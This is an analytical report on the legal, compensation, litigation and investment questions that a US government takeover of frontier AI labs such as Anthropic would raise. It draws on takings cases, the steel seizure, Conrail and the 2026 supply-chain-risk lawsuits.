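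Owners would have a much stronger takings claim against an order to hand over model weights than against AB 2013. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that AB 2013 doesn't require developers to publish weights. Hattingh also finds takings law an awkward fit for AB 2013, because publication destroys a secret without transferring it to anyone. If the government took a copy of a lab's weights, it would acquire the property and use it.

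If the government copied a lab's model weights, the lab would still have its own copy, so its loss would depend on how the government used the other. If a federal project kept the weights secret and used them only for research, the loss might be no more than a license fee. If the project gave them to a rival lab, the owner could lose most of their value as a trade secret, much as Monsanto feared when the Environmental Protection Agency used its data to evaluate competitors' products. Sharing methods between labs is one of the expected gains from a merger, and the government would pay less for it if it already owned the labs.

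Congress could reduce the legal risk by giving owners a way to claim payment. Musser contrasts *Monsanto*, in which the Court accepted arbitration over the value of the data, with *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). In that case a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas and gave them no way to seek compensation. Musser adds that the government sometimes owes nothing for property it takes in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court denied payment for oil terminals in Manila that the army had blown up as the Japanese approached, though the army had paid for the fuel it used. A government that deleted a dangerous model might therefore owe nothing, while one that took the model for its own use would still have to pay.

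Compulsory transfers of stock are closer to *Horne* than to *Penn Central*. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for half ownership would have transferred about $815 billion of Anthropic stock at the December 3 price. Owners would compare this to the government's claim on the raisin crop in *Horne*. Supporters might answer that the transfer is a tax paid in shares and that taxes aren't normally takings, but courts would closely scrutinize a levy on a handful of companies.

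### Owners who depend on the state

Shareholders may get no compensation if the government was keeping their company from failing when it took control. The insurer AIG was about to run out of cash in September 2008 when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it up to $85 billion in return for 79.9 percent of its equity. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued for at least $25 billion.

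In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand AIG stock in exchange for its loan. The court awarded Starr, an AIG shareholder, no damages because it found that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. Two years later an appeals court overturned the finding of illegality, ruling that any claim over the new stock belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. AIG's existing shareholders kept about a fifth of the company and received no damages for the dilution.

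Shareholders in Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, received nothing when the government nationalized it in February 2008. Customers had lined up to withdraw their savings in September 2007, and public loans and guarantees had kept the bank open until the takeover. The compensation law required an independent valuer to assume that all state support had ended and that the bank had entered insolvency proceedings, so he valued the shares at zero. The shareholders argued that the bank had more assets than debts and that the government would profit at their expense, but they lost in the English courts and, in 2012, at the European Court of Human Rights.

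Congress couldn't dictate a price in the same way. It once ordered that the payment for a company's lock and dam exclude the right to collect tolls, which made up most of their value. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court ruled that judges, not Congress, decide what compensation is just, and that the tolls had to count. But if an American court concluded that a lab would have failed without help, it could reach a result like Northern Rock's on its own, as the Court of Federal Claims did with AIG.

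Anthropic was nowhere near that position in December 2026. It could get there if official pressure set off the decline that jhallard describes and the government had to guarantee the lab's debts. The Treasury would cite AIG and offer very little. The owners would reply that the government had caused the collapse, which is a stronger argument than Starr had, because the government hadn't caused AIG's mortgage losses. They would still have to prove that the pressure, rather than a rival's better model, had ruined the company.

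### What Anthropic would cost

In early November, when Porcaro wrote about a seizure, Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that price, a 51 percent stake would have cost $714 billion. The cost has since risen, but reports differ on how much because they count the shares differently. CNA put the company's value at $1.63 trillion on December 3, less than the $2 trillion Anews reported for the first day of trading, even though the stock had risen in between.

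CNA seems to count only existing shares. Inquisitr says the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering price was "fully diluted", meaning it also counted shares the company would have to issue later, for example when employees exercise their options. That valuation implies about 18.1 billion shares, which would be worth $2.2 trillion at the December 3 price. A government that took the existing shares but not the options and convertible notes would soon have new co-owners, so it would have to settle those claims too. The full price is probably between CNA's figure and $2.2 trillion, because employees would have had to pay to exercise their options.

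Federal spending came to about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, which gives a sense of scale:

| Valuation of Anthropic | All shares | 51 percent | All shares as a share of annual federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, early 2026 | $380 billion | $194 billion | 5% |
| Funding round, May 2026 | $965 billion | $492 billion | 14% |
| Target for the share sale, November 2026 | $1.4 trillion | $714 billion | 20% |
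| December 3, 2026, existing shares | $1.63 trillion | $831 billion | 23% |
| December 3, 2026, fully diluted | $2.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 32% |

Buying 51 percent of Anthropic would be poor value because the founders could still outvote the government. A full purchase would cost a little less than the price suggests, since the government would also get the company's cash, perhaps $200 billion after the share sale. But buying only one lab would bring no gain from pooling. Adding xAI by buying all of SpaceX, at the $1.77 trillion it was worth when it went public in June, would bring the total to about $3.4 trillion, nearly half of a year's federal spending.

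Porcaro expects that owners might also ask for a takeover premium. Buyers of whole companies often pay 20 to 40 percent above the market price, and a 25 percent premium on $1.63 trillion would add about $408 billion. The government could answer with a rule from *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. Boston* (1910), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that compensation depends on what the owner has lost, not on what the taker has gained. Under that rule, a small shareholder who could have sold for $122 on the stock exchange has lost $122 and would be owed no premium.

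### Whether control could come cheap

Holmes's rule would also help a government that took only the Class T and Class F shares, because the holders would lose shares with no claim on profits, even though the government would gain control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003) would help the government even more. Washington State took the interest on small sums that lawyers held for their clients. The Supreme Court treated the interest as the clients' property but held, 5–4, that the state owed them nothing, because they couldn't have earned any interest after costs. The government could argue that Anthropic's trust has similarly lost nothing of monetary value.

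A court might instead ask what a willing buyer would pay for control. That price could be fairly low. Porcaro notes that Alphabet's nonvoting stock trades at only a slight discount to its voting stock. If votes were worth 1 percent of Anthropic, the control shares would cost about $16 billion, but they could cost several hundred billion if the court based the price on a takeover premium. No market exists for either kind of share, so the judge would have to rely mostly on expert testimony.

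Porcaro thinks the ordinary shareholders would have a surprisingly weak claim of their own. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that the trust might act against their financial interests. That warning would count against them because courts applying *Penn Central* consider investors' expectations. But the investors accepted that particular trustees might sacrifice profit for the company's stated purpose, and it's hard to argue that they also accepted whatever a future defense secretary might want.

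*Pewee* is a bigger obstacle to a low price. The government argued in that case that it hadn't taken the mine, because the company kept its title and ran the business much as before. The Court disagreed and found that the government had taken possession and control. Anthropic's shareholders could argue that if the government took two shares in order to run the company, it would likewise have taken the company. The government would reply that it had only become a shareholder, with the powers the charter already gave to whoever held those shares.

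The outcome would probably depend on how the government used its control. If it kept Anthropic selling to customers and the ordinary stock fell by a tenth, the shareholders would have a *Penn Central* claim over about $163 billion, and they could easily lose the case. If it moved the chips to classified research and the stock lost nine-tenths of its value, the shareholders would lose nearly $1.5 trillion, and few judges would accept that the government had taken only the two control shares. A government that built its project for speed would want those chips, so the cheap route best suits one that wants a veto over the lab and would otherwise leave it alone.

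The control that comes with high-vote shares might also disappear when the government took them. These shares often convert to ordinary ones when they change hands, as Alphabet's do on most transfers, and a seizure might count as a transfer. A lab that feared a takeover could write such a conversion clause into its charter, and the government would then need a statute to get around it.

Porcaro calls a seizure unlikely anytime soon. If one happened, a court would probably accept a price far below $1.63 trillion for the two shares themselves. But if the ordinary shareholders had lost most of their money, the court would be much less likely to find that the government owed nothing more.

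### When payment would cost time

Compensation by itself doesn't slow research, because the money goes from the Treasury to shareholders and the labs can keep using their chips. The Constitution doesn't require the government to pay before it takes the property, as long as owners have a reliable way to get the money afterward, and they can sue for it in the Court of Federal Claims. When Congress transferred several bankrupt railroads to a new company, Conrail, in 1976, the trains kept running while the two sides argued over the price. More than four years later, the government settled with the estate of Penn Central, one of the railroads, for $2.1 billion.

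Congress is the most likely source of delay. An agency can't normally commit the government to a purchase that Congress hasn't funded, but a permanent fund pays court judgments without a new vote. Congress might respond to a $16 billion award for control shares with little more than angry hearings, but it would almost certainly intervene if the fund had to pay $1.6 trillion. In a crisis, the vote could come quickly. In 2008, Congress approved $700 billion for troubled banks in two weeks, after the House had first voted no and the stock market had plunged. That sum is almost exactly what 51 percent of Anthropic would have cost at the November target. A takeover meant only to speed up research would seem much less urgent, and the new Congress might prefer to spend the money on something else.

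Borrowing would be easier. The Treasury borrowed about $2.75 trillion in three months in the spring of 2020. Borrowing $1.63 trillion at 4 percent interest would cost about $65 billion a year, a lasting but bearable expense. The legal limit on federal debt, which Congress set at $41.1 trillion in 2025, could be an obstacle. The debt passed $38 trillion that October and was growing by about $2 trillion a year. By the end of 2026, a full purchase would probably push it over the limit, so lawmakers who opposed the takeover could block the money by refusing to raise the limit, even if an earlier law had authorized the spending.

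A dispute over the price could slow the project even if no judge ordered it to stop. Amazon and Alphabet are both suppliers and part owners of Anthropic. If the Treasury paid only for the control shares, they would have little reason to finish a data center early or lend engineers to the project. A government that cared mainly about speed might do better to offer every shareholder 10 percent above the market price, about $163 billion extra in total, in exchange for dropping their claims.

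## Whether lawsuits could delay a takeover

A lab's owners could sue over whether the government may take the lab, or over how much it owes them. A dispute over the price needn't interrupt the lab's work, but a judge who finds that the government lacked authority can order it to give the lab back. Any delay therefore depends mainly on whether Congress has authorized the takeover.

### The steel seizure of 1952

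President Harry Truman tried a takeover without authority from Congress during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike. On April 8, 1952, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to run the mills for the government, so production continued.

The companies sued immediately. One judge refused to intervene on April 9, but another, David Pine, blocked the seizure on April 29. An appeals court suspended Pine's order a day later, so the government kept the mills while the Supreme Court considered the case. On June 2, the justices ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, 55 days after he ordered the seizure. He returned the mills, and the workers began a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

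Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found no basis for the seizure in either. Laws at the time allowed some seizures, but Truman hadn't used them, and his lawyers called the procedure in the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Justice Robert Jackson argued in an influential concurring opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against its wishes. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes in 1947 and decided against it. A lab's owners could make a similar argument today, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

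Truman's lawyers also argued that the companies could wait and sue for money. The Court answered that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unauthorized seizure. That doubt gives owners a much stronger case for getting their property back.

If the government held a lab for 55 days, it could copy the weights in the first few hours. A court could order officials to delete the copies, but the officials would still know what they had learned. The government would gain little else from the seizure, because 55 days is too short to merge several labs and train a new frontier model.

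### What the Defense Production Act allows

Officials have come closer to using the Defense Production Act on a frontier lab than to using any other law that might support a takeover. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24 and gave them three days to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. He said that if they refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the act to make it supply its models without restrictions. He chose the designation, so no court has ruled on whether the act would have allowed him to force Anthropic to supply its models this way.

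The Defense Production Act gives the president power mainly over contracts. The president can require a company to accept a defense order and fill it before other customers' orders. A company that deliberately disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab, but its executives could go to prison for up to a year.

The government could probably order a model that a lab already sells, but it would have more trouble ordering the lab to remove the model's restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could argue that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are regular terms, and that a model retrained without them would be a new product. The government could reply that it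 wants the same model under a different contract. That reply is plausible for the Pentagon's version of Claude, because the court found that Anthropic's limits on its use exist only in the contract, but it is less plausible for refusals trained into a model's weights.

The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. He could try to use this power to make cloud companies reserve data-center capacity for a federal project, which would provide some of the benefit of pooling chips without changing who owns them. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. In April 2020 the government used it to keep masks and gloves in the country, a small intervention compared with reassigning a cloud company's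 chips.

President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act more mildly in 2023, when he required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. None of the act's current powers would let the government take a lab's shares, appoint its directors or make its researchers work. Most of these powers also expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

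The law on military conscription still gives the president a stronger power. If a company refuses an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, the president may take possession of its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. A president could place such an order with a lab, wait for it to refuse and then seize its facilities. But Congress wrote the provision in 1948 with factories in mind. The lab's owners would argue that access to an AI model is a service, that general-purpose models aren't exclusively military, and that a right to occupy buildings doesn't include a right to the company's shares.

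A president who cited a weak statute might still do better in court than one who cited none. In its California case, Anthropic argued that President Donald Trump had exceeded his powers when he told every agency to stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin cited *Youngstown* but rejected this claim, partly because the Supreme Court held in 1994 that exceeding a statute isn't in itself a constitutional violation. Telling agencies what to buy is also much closer to a president's ordinary job than seizing a company. Owners could still sue the officials who carried out a seizure, but the case would be about the statute's wording, and judges often defer to the executive on national security.

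### How quickly courts acted on Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk is the best guide to how fast courts would act in a case about a frontier lab. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on February 27, and Hegseth issued the formal findings under two laws on March 3. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in Lin's court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In both, the company claimed that officials had punished it for its public statements, denied it a fair hearing, exceeded their authority and acted without good reasons.

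Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency order to lift the suspension. On August 27, 171 days after the filing, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and refused to delay her order by even a week. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* confirms that she made the ban on enforcement permanent.

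The D.C. Circuit never suspended the designation it was reviewing. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges refused Anthropic's emergency request on April 8. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The court heard the case on May 19 and ruled for the government, two to one, on September 25, 200 days after the filing.

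Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

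The two courts reached opposite results partly because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns the risk of an adversary compromising a military system, while the one in Washington covers manipulation by any person. The Washington judges also deferred more to the government. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favor. If judges read the Defense Production Act this way, a president could interpret it very broadly. But they may defer less when the government tries to seize a company than when it chooses its own suppliers.

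For a takeover, an early suspension would matter more than the date of the final judgment. If Lin had frozen a merger of three labs for 171 days, the project would have lost about five and a half months, roughly 70 percent of the eight months it might gain by pooling the labs' chips. In Washington, by contrast, the government could enforce its designation throughout the case. Courts would probably be more likely to suspend a takeover than the designation, because owners would lose their whole company, a harm that is hard to describe as "contained".

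The government's legal position might improve with time if no judge blocked a takeover early. Lin noted that courts sometimes leave an unlawful measure in place when canceling it would be very disruptive, though she saw no such danger in Anthropic's case. A government that had already merged the labs' staff and systems could argue more convincingly that reversing the takeover would be very disruptive.

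### Free speech and fair procedure

Free-speech and due-process claims could stop a takeover even if Congress had authorized it and the government had paid in full. Courts treat the loss of these constitutional rights as an injury that money can't repair, so they are more willing to block the government's action while a case continues.

To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The courts in Anthropic's two cases disagreed about the motive. Lin relied on Trump's and Hegseth's public posts and on the thinness of the official justification, a four-page memo. She also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national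 security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the Washington judges attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and found no causal link to the company's speech.

If the government took over only Anthropic, the company would probably make the same claim and cite the insults officials have posted since February. A law covering every lab above a certain size would be much harder to attack as retaliation, but it would cost far more.

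A lab might also argue that training a model is expression, so an order to retrain one compels speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the answer might differ if an AI system made the choices. The argument would matter most under soft nationalization, because a government that owned the lab would be retraining its own model.

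Due process normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes something away. Lin found that Anthropic should have had that chance and that officials had not shown an urgent need to skip it. The Washington judges excused the omission because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October brief in which 17 former officials objected that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before formally making it. In a takeover, the government could reduce the risk of losing a due process challenge by giving each lab a few weeks' notice and a hearing, but this would also give researchers time to find other jobs.

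### Suits for money

Owners sue for compensation under the Tucker Act of 1887. The Court of Federal Claims can award them money but generally can't order the government to give a company back.

In *Monsanto*, the trade-secrets case, the Supreme Court said that judges can't block a taking for public use that is "duly authorized by law" if the owner can sue for compensation afterward. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), a landowner challenged a Pennsylvania township's order to open the small graveyard on her farm to the public during the day. The Court held that the government violates the Constitution as soon as it takes property without paying, so owners can sue in federal court immediately. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges still shouldn't block takings where owners have a reliable way to get paid.

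A government that wants to keep courts from stopping the takeover has to leave the labs' owners a way to get compensation. Spencer Ackerman's plan to confiscate the labs without compensation would give judges a reason to stop it. Musser thinks courts would be less likely to second-guess the amount of compensation if Congress also required arbitration over it.

Congress relied on the Tucker Act when it created Conrail. Under a law signed in January 1974, Conrail would take over the bankrupt railroads' lines and pay largely in its own securities. Creditors objected that the securities might be worth very little, and that the railroads would keep losing money while officials drew up the plan. In June a federal court in Philadelphia blocked parts of the law. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in December, in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases*. It held that the creditors could sue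 under the Tucker Act for any shortfall because Congress had not taken that right away.

Conrail took over the lines on April 1, 1976, 15 months after the Supreme Court's ruling. Planning took up most of that time, and Congress had barred any court from blocking the transfer. The two sides then spent years arguing before a special court over what the tracks, land and equipment would have been worth without the new law. Some smaller estates took longer to settle than Penn Central's.

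Because the railroads were already bankrupt, their creditors had few alternatives to Conrail. The owners of a profitable or fast-growing lab would have more to lose and more money for lawyers, so they would have a strong incentive to challenge the government's authority to take over the lab as well as its valuation.

### How quickly Congress could act

A new law could remove most doubts about authority, but Congress would have to pass it first. Britain's Parliament authorized government control of a steelmaker in one day. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, had stopped ordering enough raw materials for the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and ministers feared that the furnaces would go cold and be impossible to restart. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament returned from its Easter break and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which became law that evening. The act let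 ministers direct the company, enter its plant by force and order supplies. Jingye remained the owner, so the act was closer to taking only the control shares of a lab than to buying it.

Britain's example probably understates how long Congress would need. The British government had a large majority and controlled Parliament's timetable, and British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament. In the United States, a bill needs the approval of both houses and the president, and usually the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in two weeks. But in June 1952, after the Supreme Court ruled against him, Truman asked Congress for power to seize the steel mills, and it refused, even though the country was at war and the steelworkers were on strike. A Congress that saw no immediate danger might take a year to pass a bill to speed up AI research, or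 never pass one.

A rushed bill might also leave gaps that owners could use in court. Congress would need to say whether the government was taking all the shares, only the control shares or particular assets, and to override any charter clause that would cancel the shares' votes when they changed hands. Congress could borrow from a 1931 law on land, under which the government gets title as soon as it files a declaration and deposits the compensation it estimates it owes. The owner can then dispute the amount without delaying construction.

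### The likely delay under three kinds of authority

The steel, Anthropic and railroad cases suggest rough ranges for the delay, though none of them involved the seizure of an AI lab:

| Authority for the takeover | Time to obtain it | Likely delay from lawsuits | Chance that a court ends the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order alone | Days | Two or three weeks to a first suspension; perhaps two to four months to a Supreme Court ruling | High |
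| Existing statute | Days to weeks | None if judges let the government proceed; about six months or more if they suspend the takeover | Moderate for defense orders, high for taking shares |
| New act of Congress | One or two weeks in an emergency; otherwise a year or more, or never | Little, provided that owners can sue for payment | Low |

An executive order would be the fastest way to begin a takeover, but it would probably be the least likely of the three routes to succeed. An existing statute would work for getting priority access to models or data centers, but it would be a poor basis for taking a lab's shares. A new act would be the safest in court, though staff and investors would learn of the plan months in advance from the public debate in Congress.

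The government could avoid most of these lawsuits by getting the owners to agree. If every lab's board and largest shareholders accepted an offer, nobody with much at stake would challenge the government's authority, though a few dissenting shareholders could still sue over the price. Without such an agreement, a court might suspend the transfer after the government had announced it. Researchers could then leave before the project had gained any speed from combining the labs' chips.

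## Whether private investment would stop, and who would replace it

Investors, like researchers, can react before a takeover happens. Frontier labs order chips long before they bring in revenue, so a lab may have to slow down as soon as new investors ask for better terms or a bank postpones a loan.

### How fear of a takeover raises the cost of money

Expropriation risk is the chance, as investors judge it, that the state will take an asset for less than its worth. Suppose investors see a yearly chance *h* of a takeover and expect to recover a fraction *r* of their money if it happens. On average they expect to lose *h* × (1 − *r*) of their investment each year, so they require roughly that much more return:

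extra return ≈ *h* × (1 − *r*)

If investors expect a 5 percent chance each year of a government takeover in which they recover half their money, the annual return they require rises by about 2.5 percentage points. A $100 billion data center that earns $12 billion a year is worth building if investors require 10 percent, but not if they require 12.5 percent.

| What investors expect if a takeover happens | 1% yearly chance | 5% yearly chance | 10% yearly chance |
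|---|---|---|---|
| Full market value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half their money back | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| A tenth of their money back | 0.9 points | 4.5 points | 9 points |

In principle, the first row applies to American investors because of the Fifth Amendment, so even a likely takeover would cost them nothing. The last row would apply if the government took only a lab's control shares, moved its chips to secret research and persuaded a court that it owed the ordinary shareholders nothing. The takeover methods expected to cost the Treasury least would therefore discourage investment the most beforehand.

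The formula assumes a steady risk, but a takeover bill in Congress would concentrate the risk in a few months. Suppose the builder of that data center sees a 30 percent chance that the bill will pass this year and cost it half its investment. Its expected loss from building now is $15 billion, which is more than the $12 billion of earnings it would give up by waiting a year for the vote. It should wait, even though the data center would be profitable if the bill failed. Debate over a takeover bill could hold up construction for months.

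### What research on nationalization has found

Much of the research on nationalization and investment concerns oil. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. If governments similarly took over AI labs that became valuable, investors would bear the losses of the labs that failed but lose control of the successful ones, and the state would dispute how much compensation it owed them.

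Bohn and Deacon, in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (2000), found that insecure ownership reduced investment across whole economies. It also slowed oil production, which needs a lot of upfront investment, but sped up deforestation, which needs little. Labs do both kinds of work, so owners who feared a takeover might postpone the next big training run, which needs a lot of upfront investment, and sell as much access to the current model as they could.

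These studies draw heavily on countries where courts protect owners less than American courts do, so they probably overstate the risk for a lab. The closest American evidence is disputed. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Regime Uncertainty* (1997) that private investment stayed low in the late 1930s partly because business owners feared for their property under President Franklin Roosevelt. He cited surveys of executives and the extra interest lenders demanded on long-term corporate bonds. Many economists put more weight on the tighter monetary policy and budget cuts that caused a second slump in 1937.

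### Anthropic after February and June

The government gave Anthropic's investors two reasons to worry in 2026, and they put in more money after each. The first was the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, as saying that businesses would now "put pencils down" on projects with the company. AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists the early damage as Anthropic's executives described it. One customer paused a $15 million deal, and another halved a $10 million one. Two financial firms refused to sign contracts worth $80 million unless they could cancel at any time. The company also cut its forecast of annual public-sector revenue from more than $500 million to about $350 million.

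The executives feared eventual losses of several billion dollars, but they were suing the government and had reason to stress the harm. The losses they could identify came to a few hundred million dollars. Meanwhile, the company's annualized revenue rose from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion. Cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of that, according to Quartz (2026), so about $50 billion was new.

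The second shock was more serious because it reached ordinary customers. On June 12, eleven days after confidentially filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. The Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone to be sure of complying. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected such orders to have a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model and foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

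The department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter. In the third, it grew 47 percent, to $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. Zvi blames the slowdown mainly on models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, along with customers' concerns about data retention and perhaps a seasonal dip, though the timing also fits the view that the shutdown drove customers away.

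Anthropic described both episodes in its S-1. Mint quotes the company's warning that the February measures could cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", and reports that government contracts account for less than 1 percent of its revenue. Anthropic also warned that officials could restrict its models again. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action". Nolan adds that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, as the two financial firms already had.

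Investors bought the shares despite these warnings. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 but sold 980 million at $83. The stock closed its first day at $97.17, although the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 percent since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On the same day, chief executive Dario Amodei promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Shareholders had therefore been warned that the company might clash with the government again.

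The yield on Anthropic's junior debt puts a rough upper limit on how likely lenders thought a takeover was. Zvi puts that yield at around 8.5 percent, about 4.5 points more than the Treasury would pay if it borrowed at 4 percent. If lenders expected to recover half their money after a disaster, the gap implies that they saw at most a 9 percent chance of one each year. That figure covers every danger they saw, including ordinary bankruptcy and a collapse of the AI boom, so the chance they gave to a takeover must be smaller.

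None of this shows how investors would react to a takeover, because neither measure threatened anyone's shares. The designation was also narrow. Amodei said it applied only to customers' direct use of Claude in military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on everything else, according to Fortune (2026). A judge suspended the government's main measures within a month. Investors learned that a fast-growing lab can survive a dispute with the Pentagon, but little about what they would recover if the government took over the lab.

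### Intel and the talks on AI stakes

Intel's shareholders did well after the government took a 10 percent stake in August 2025. By June 2026, the company's value had quintupled and the government's stake had grown from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to a Reuters column by Mike Dolan. Private investors also bought in. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, announced a $2 billion investment a few days before the government's deal, and Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment a month after it.

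The Intel deal is a weak guide to what a takeover would do. Intel was struggling and needed money, whereas investors were competing to fund the frontier labs. The government also took only a minority stake and promised to be mostly passive. Demand for chips rose over the same months, so the stake may explain little of the gain. Even so, Trump told Fortune in May that he "should have asked for more", which may worry the next company that negotiates with him.

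The June talks about government stakes in AI companies produced no clear market reaction. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded stock, so there was no share price to show their investors' reaction. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in a public share sale the same month. That suggests the talks didn't deter many investors, though they were also investing in SpaceX's rocket business. Dolan calls it an open question whether state stakes attract private capital, by making a company look too big to fail, or drive it away.

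### How much money the government would have to replace

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after first-quarter results. The federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on all research and development. The National Science Foundation gets about $9 billion of that, and the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds most of the national laboratories' basic research, gets a little over $8 billion.

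Anthropic's compute bills alone would be about four times the combined annual budgets of those two agencies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30. The contract with SpaceX has grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the monthly payment as about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. At that rate, the contract would cost about one and a half times NASA's budget each year.

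If the government took over the labs, the Treasury wouldn't have to replace the whole $725 billion. The four companies pay for much of their construction with profits from advertising, cloud services and shopping, which would continue. Many of the new data centers also serve ordinary cloud customers. But the companies build because they expect AI to be profitable, and taking the most valuable labs would weaken that expectation. If the companies cut their plans by a tenth, the country would lose about $72 billion of investment a year, about four times the combined budgets of the two science agencies.

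A cut in investment would slow the project gradually. If it reduced the growth of the largest training runs from fivefold a year to fourfold, the project would fall another 0.14 years (ln 1.25 / ln 5) behind the fivefold pace each year. In about five years, it would lose the eight months it had gained by pooling three labs' chips. The Treasury could prevent this by spending more, but it would have to raise its spending every year, because private companies would have done so.

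### What the project would lose if it stopped selling

A government project could stop serving customers and put every chip into research, but at Anthropic this would redirect at most about a third of computing spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least 66 percent of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, at most 27 percent to serving paying customers, and about 7 percent to free users.

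If the project stopped serving both groups, it could raise its research computing by about half. Under the formula for pooled chips, this would save ln 1.5 / ln 5 of a year, or about three months, if the chips that had served customers worked equally well for research. The project would lose the revenue every year in exchange for this one-time gain.

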